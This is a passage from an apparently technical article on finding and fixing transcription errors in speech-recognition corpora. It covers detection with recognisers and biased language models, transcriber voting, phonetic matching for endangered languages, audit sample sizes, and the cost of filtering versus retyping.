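The score also depends on the model behind the aligner. For a corpus of Russian audiobooks, Bakhturina and colleagues had only a weak recogniser, fine-tuned on 80 hours of Russian. They ran the aligner with three search settings and kept the clips on which the results matched. They then retrained the recogniser on two thirds of the books and used it to realign the remaining third. They repeated this for each third, so they never realigned a book with a recogniser trained on it. The average WER between the recogniser's output and the books fell from 45.8% to 18.8%. Part of that fall probably comes from the recogniser learning the vocabulary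 of old novels.

### A second recogniser, with and without a hint

Comparing each transcript with a recogniser's output catches missing, extra and substituted words, but it also flags many harmless differences. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) reports a manual check of 200 clips on which Whisper and the human transcript disagreed. In 66 of them, Whisper's text was still accurate enough for many purposes, as with "yep" for "yup".

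The comparison overlooks any error that the recogniser also makes, such as a dropped "thank you" that it learned from European Parliament transcripts.

A biased language model, built mostly from the clip's own transcript, reduces the false alarms because the recogniser favours the transcript's words and outputs others only where the audio clearly doesn't match. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Methods for the Automatic Detection of Errors in Manual Transcription*, tested this on real errors. Skilled transcribers had typed 11,903 Mandarin sentences, and people who listened again found and corrected errors in 1,810 of them (15.2%).

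The team compared three detectors:

- An ordinary recogniser transcribed each sentence, and a program flagged it if the WER against the transcript was too high.
- The same recogniser used a language model built from the sentence's transcript and the 100 most common words in the training data.
- An aligner assigned the transcript's sounds to the frames, while a phone recogniser estimated the sound of each frame without the transcript. A program measured how far the two differed at each frame and flagged sentences where the difference varied a lot, since a wrong word produces a peak.

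The table gives each detector's equal error rate and the number of sentences that rate implies. Here, the equal error rate is both the share of wrong sentences the detector misses and the share of correct sentences it flags.

| Detector | Equal error rate | Wrong sentences found (of 1,810) | Correct sentences flagged (of 10,093) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recogniser | 38.6% | 1,111 | 3,898 |
| Biased language model | 32.0% | 1,232 | 3,225 |
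| Alignment against phone recogniser | 34.1% | 1,193 | 3,443 |

With the biased language model, a reviewer would have to listen to 37% of the sentences to find 68% of the wrong ones. About 28% of the flagged sentences would contain an error, compared with 15% of sentences picked at random. None of the detectors can find a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, and Mandarin has many characters that sound alike. The recogniser had a WER of about 11%, so a current one would probably raise fewer false alarms.

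Developers still use the method. For *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), professional annotators typed every transcript and experienced reviewers checked them. A biased language model then flagged 10% of the segments. In a sample of the flagged segments, about 40% had minor errors. The reviewers fixed these, but the unflagged 90% may also contain errors.

### Agreement among several models

When a corpus has no transcripts, developers can keep only the clips on which two recognisers agree. *PersianVox* (2026) describes a Persian corpus filtered this way with a CTC model and a transducer, because models of different designs tend to make different mistakes. The larger model's text becomes the label. The team also discards a clip if the error rate over its first or last seven characters is above 50%, which catches bad cuts.

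Several speech recognition models can vote on whether an existing transcript is correct, as four did when Lebryk and colleagues checked VoxPopuli. The corrections that people made but the panel missed were mostly to formatting. The choice of models matters a great deal, though, because models can share a transcript's error. Six of the 11 models in that study left out a spoken "thank you" that was also missing from the reference, so a panel drawn from those six would have confirmed the mistake.

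Models can also flag doubtful passages for people to judge. *asr_eval* (2026) describes a tool that lines up the output of several recognisers under the reference transcript and highlights the differences. The team tried it on 92 recordings that one person had transcribed and another had verified, and still found many errors, as well as places where the reference allowed only one of several valid wordings.

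### Repeated human transcription

Voting among transcribers works well for scattered mistakes, but it makes shared mistakes more common. If three people each get a word wrong 10% of the time, independently, at least two of them will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if each has an 80% chance of hearing the stressed "been" of African American English as "Ben", the majority will be wrong about 90% of the time.

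The LibriCrowd team used voting to cut the errors in crowdsourced transcripts by nearly half. In *Correcting Automated and Manual Speech Transcription Errors using Warped Language Models* (2021), Namazifar, Malik and colleagues at Amazon treated the consensus of at least three transcribers as correct. Single human transcripts had a word error rate of 12.38% against that consensus.

They then tried to correct the single transcripts automatically. A language model that saw only the text made them slightly worse (12.44%). When it also had a recogniser's best guesses at the same audio, the WER fell to 11.07%. Nearly all of the gain came from speech that the recogniser handled well:

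| Recogniser's WER on the clip | Human transcript | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.65% | 2.36% |
| Above 0 and below 25% | 12.83% | 12.04% |
| 25 to 50% | 25.08% | 25.37% |
| 50 to 100% | 45.59% | 47.03% |

Automatic correction of this kind would therefore help least, or do harm, for speakers whom recognisers already transcribe badly.

### Field recordings of endangered languages

Linguists who document endangered languages often have a few hours of recordings and no recogniser for the language. Their transcripts may be partial, or mixed with notes and translations. In *That doesn't sound right*, Le Ferrand, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested two quality measures that don't need such a recogniser.

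One measure is the phonetic distance match. A phone recogniser that works across languages transcribes the sounds, and a program converts both the sounds and the transcript into plain letters. The score is found by dividing the number of changes needed to turn one into the other by the length, then subtracting the result from 1. If the transcript has "salama" and the sounds convert to "solama", one letter in six differs and the score is 0.83. The other measure is the confidence of a CTC alignment from a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on English.

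The team took clean corpora in five languages and damaged a fifth of the training transcripts in each. In one version they removed three words from each of these transcripts, in another they cut off the second half, and in a third they swapped in the text of another clip. They then discarded the worst-scoring fifth of the clips, or a random fifth, and trained a recogniser on the rest. The table gives the WER averaged over the five languages:

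| Damage | No filter | Random fifth discarded | Filtered by phonetic match | Filtered by CTC confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three words removed | 32.5% | 43.5% | 32.8% | 37.9% |
| Second half cut off | 36.5% | 39.2% | 35.1% | 41.2% |
| Text of another clip | 47.8% | 51.0% | 33.4% | 41.7% |

The phonetic match was very good at finding swapped text and less good, but still useful, at finding a few missing words. Filtering on it helped mainly with swaps, which had done the most harm. The match did badly on cut-off transcripts in Duoxu, a language of China whose corpus has 44% of its characters outside the plain alphabet. Results for single languages are noisy, so small differences in the table mean little.

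In the experiment, the team knew that a fifth of the transcripts were bad, but a linguist with a real corpus doesn't know how many are. The best share to discard differed between two real collections of about two hours each. For Namakura, spoken in Vanuatu, the WER kept falling as the team discarded 5, 10 and then 20% of the clips. For Thulung Rai, spoken in Nepal, discarding 5% lowered the WER by several points, and discarding more raised it. When the team checked the worst-scoring 5% by hand, only 11% of those transcripts were accurate in Namakura, but 61% were accurate in Thulung Rai, so even the smallest cut to the Thulung Rai data removed good transcripts.

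### How many clips to listen to

Listening to a random sample is the only one of these methods that estimates the error rate of the whole corpus, including errors that every program overlooks. The number of clips needed is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Here p is the expected share of clips with an error, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. If p is unknown, 50% is the safe choice because it gives the largest n.

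| Margin | 5% of clips wrong | 15% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 73 | 196 | 385 |
| ±3 points | 203 | 545 | 1,068 |
| ±1 point | 1,825 | 4,899 | 9,604 |

A developer who expects errors in 15% of clips and wants to know the error rate to within 3 points needs to check 545 clips, or about an hour and a half of audio if each clip lasts ten seconds. IBM's transcribers needed 12 to 14 hours of work per hour of audio, and at that rate the audit would take 18 to 21 hours. The size of the corpus hardly matters, so 545 clips are enough for 1,000 hours of audio or 10,000.

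Each group needs its own sample because an average can hide one that is badly transcribed. If a group makes up a tenth of the corpus, only about 55 of the 545 sampled clips will come from it, and the margin of error for that group is 9 points.

Very small samples can reveal only very high error rates. For each of 28 country-language pairs in *WorldSpeech* (2026), two fluent speakers judged the same 10 segments. If all 10 are correct, the true share of bad transcripts for that pair could still be as high as 26%.

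Samir, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Approach for Auditing Multilingual Phonetic Transcript Archives*, got more information from 20 clips per language by giving a listener the easier task of choosing between two transcripts of each clip. One transcript came from the archive, which covers 77 languages and was generated by programs from ordinary spelling. The other came from a phone recogniser. A language failed if the listener preferred the archive's version for five or fewer clips, which would happen by chance only 2% of the time if the two were equally good.

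They tested the 22 languages on which recognisers and the archive disagreed most, and ten failed. In Egyptian Arabic, the listener never preferred the archive's version. The archive's creators had checked 10 clips per language and missed these problems. Training without the ten languages cut the median error on 44 unseen languages by about a quarter. A language can pass the test if the archive and the recogniser are both mediocre, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

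### Whether people really placed the boundaries

Word times need a different check, because an aligner may have placed them without anyone adjusting them afterward. Zolkepli looked for such times by counting the boundaries that fall on the 10-millisecond grid used by aligners such as MFA. If a corpus stores its times to the nearest millisecond, about 10% of the boundaries placed by people will fall on the grid by chance.

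The table gives the share for each corpus he considered for training:

| Corpus | Boundaries on the 10 ms grid |
|---|---|
| Seoul Corpus (Korean) and IFA (Dutch) | 0% |
| TIMIT | 4% |
| Buckeye | 6% |
| Switchboard, hand-marked part | 18% |
| VoxAngeles (single words, 95 languages) | 24% |
| L2-ARCTIC, part documented as hand-aligned | 89% |

About 88% of the boundaries in the L2-ARCTIC subset are still where the aligner put them, assuming that 10% of the boundaries people moved landed on the grid by chance. Reviewers may have checked the unmoved boundaries and agreed with their placement.

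A high share of boundary times ending in zero doesn't prove that an automatic aligner set them, because some annotation software may snap hand-placed boundaries to a grid. The share can also be low for automatic boundaries if someone cut the clips after alignment, which may have shifted every boundary by the same few milliseconds. It is safer to check whether the last digits of the times cluster around any one value, not just zero.

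### The corrected VoxPopuli transcripts

Artificial Analysis corrected by hand the transcripts of 628 clips, about two hours of speech, from VoxPopuli's English test set. Its staff replaced misheard words, such as "third counties" for "third countries", and added missing ones, such as "thank you". They kept real repetitions and speakers' grammatical mistakes, but deleted word fragments such as "evac-" because people transcribe them inconsistently.

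WER fell by 3.5 points for the average model, with the largest falls for Rev AI (5.4 points), Deepgram's Nova-3 (5.2) and Whisper large-v3 (5.1). Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest WER on the corrected set, 1.7%, whereas even a perfect transcriber would have scored about 3% against the old references. Some of the change may come from a new text normaliser that Artificial Analysis introduced in the same release.

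Whisper's large gain fits Lebryk and colleagues' finding that Whisper reproduced only 2% of the wrong references. Correcting references most improves the score of a model that writes what people said, and can worsen the score of one that has learned the errors. Only Google's Chirp 2 got worse, by 1.4 points, which could be due to learned errors or to a difference in transcription style.

On a set of company earnings calls, the same kind of correction lowered the average WER by 5.6 points and did not raise it for any model. Artificial Analysis dropped AMI's meeting recordings from the benchmark because correcting them would have required too many judgement calls.

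### Filtering, correcting or tolerating errors

The Mandarin test can be used to compare the costs. Suppose a 1,000-hour corpus has errors in 15.2% of its clips, and the developer uses the biased language model to find them. Suppose also that typing transcripts costs $50 an hour, the rate implied by Galvez and colleagues' estimate, and that the new transcripts have no errors.

| Approach | Cost of typing | Clips left | Wrong clips among them |
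|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything | $0 | 100% | 15.2% |
| Discard flagged clips | $0 | 63% | 7.8% |
| Retype flagged clips | about $19,000 | 100% | 4.9% |
| Retype everything | $50,000 | 100% | none |

Filtering takes almost no work, but it discards 32% of the correct clips here, and in real corpora it discards more from some speakers than from others. Retyping keeps every clip, but new transcribers add their own habits and mistakes. Noise-tolerant training also keeps the clips and needs no typing, but it can't supply a missing word or fix a faulty test set.

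Recurring errors are the easiest to correct, because one rule fixes every instance. In Multilingual LibriSpeech, a larger audiobook corpus, Bakhturina and colleagues looked for common words that a recogniser never got right. They found scanning errors such as "tlie" for "the" and "avhich" for "which", and fixed them with simple substitutions. They removed only two books because of scanning errors.

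For a new corpus, it makes sense to start with the cheap checks, and to repair before filtering so that the filter doesn't discard clips that a rule could save:

1. Listen to a clip or two from every source file. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) notes that mismatches between speech and text usually come from mixed-up files, which are fairly easy to fix early on.
2. Check the alphabet, the characters per second and, if the corpus has word times, the 10-millisecond grid.
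3. Transcribe everything with a recogniser that hasn't trained on the corpus, and write rules for the errors that recur.
4. Listen to a random sample from each source and each group of speakers.
5. Before setting a filter's cut-off, listen to clips on both sides of it and count whose clips it would remove.
6. Spend the transcription budget on the test set first, since wrong references there distort every later comparison between models.
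7. Sample the remaining training clips again. If many still lack words, retype them if the budget allows, or use a training method that tolerates missing words.
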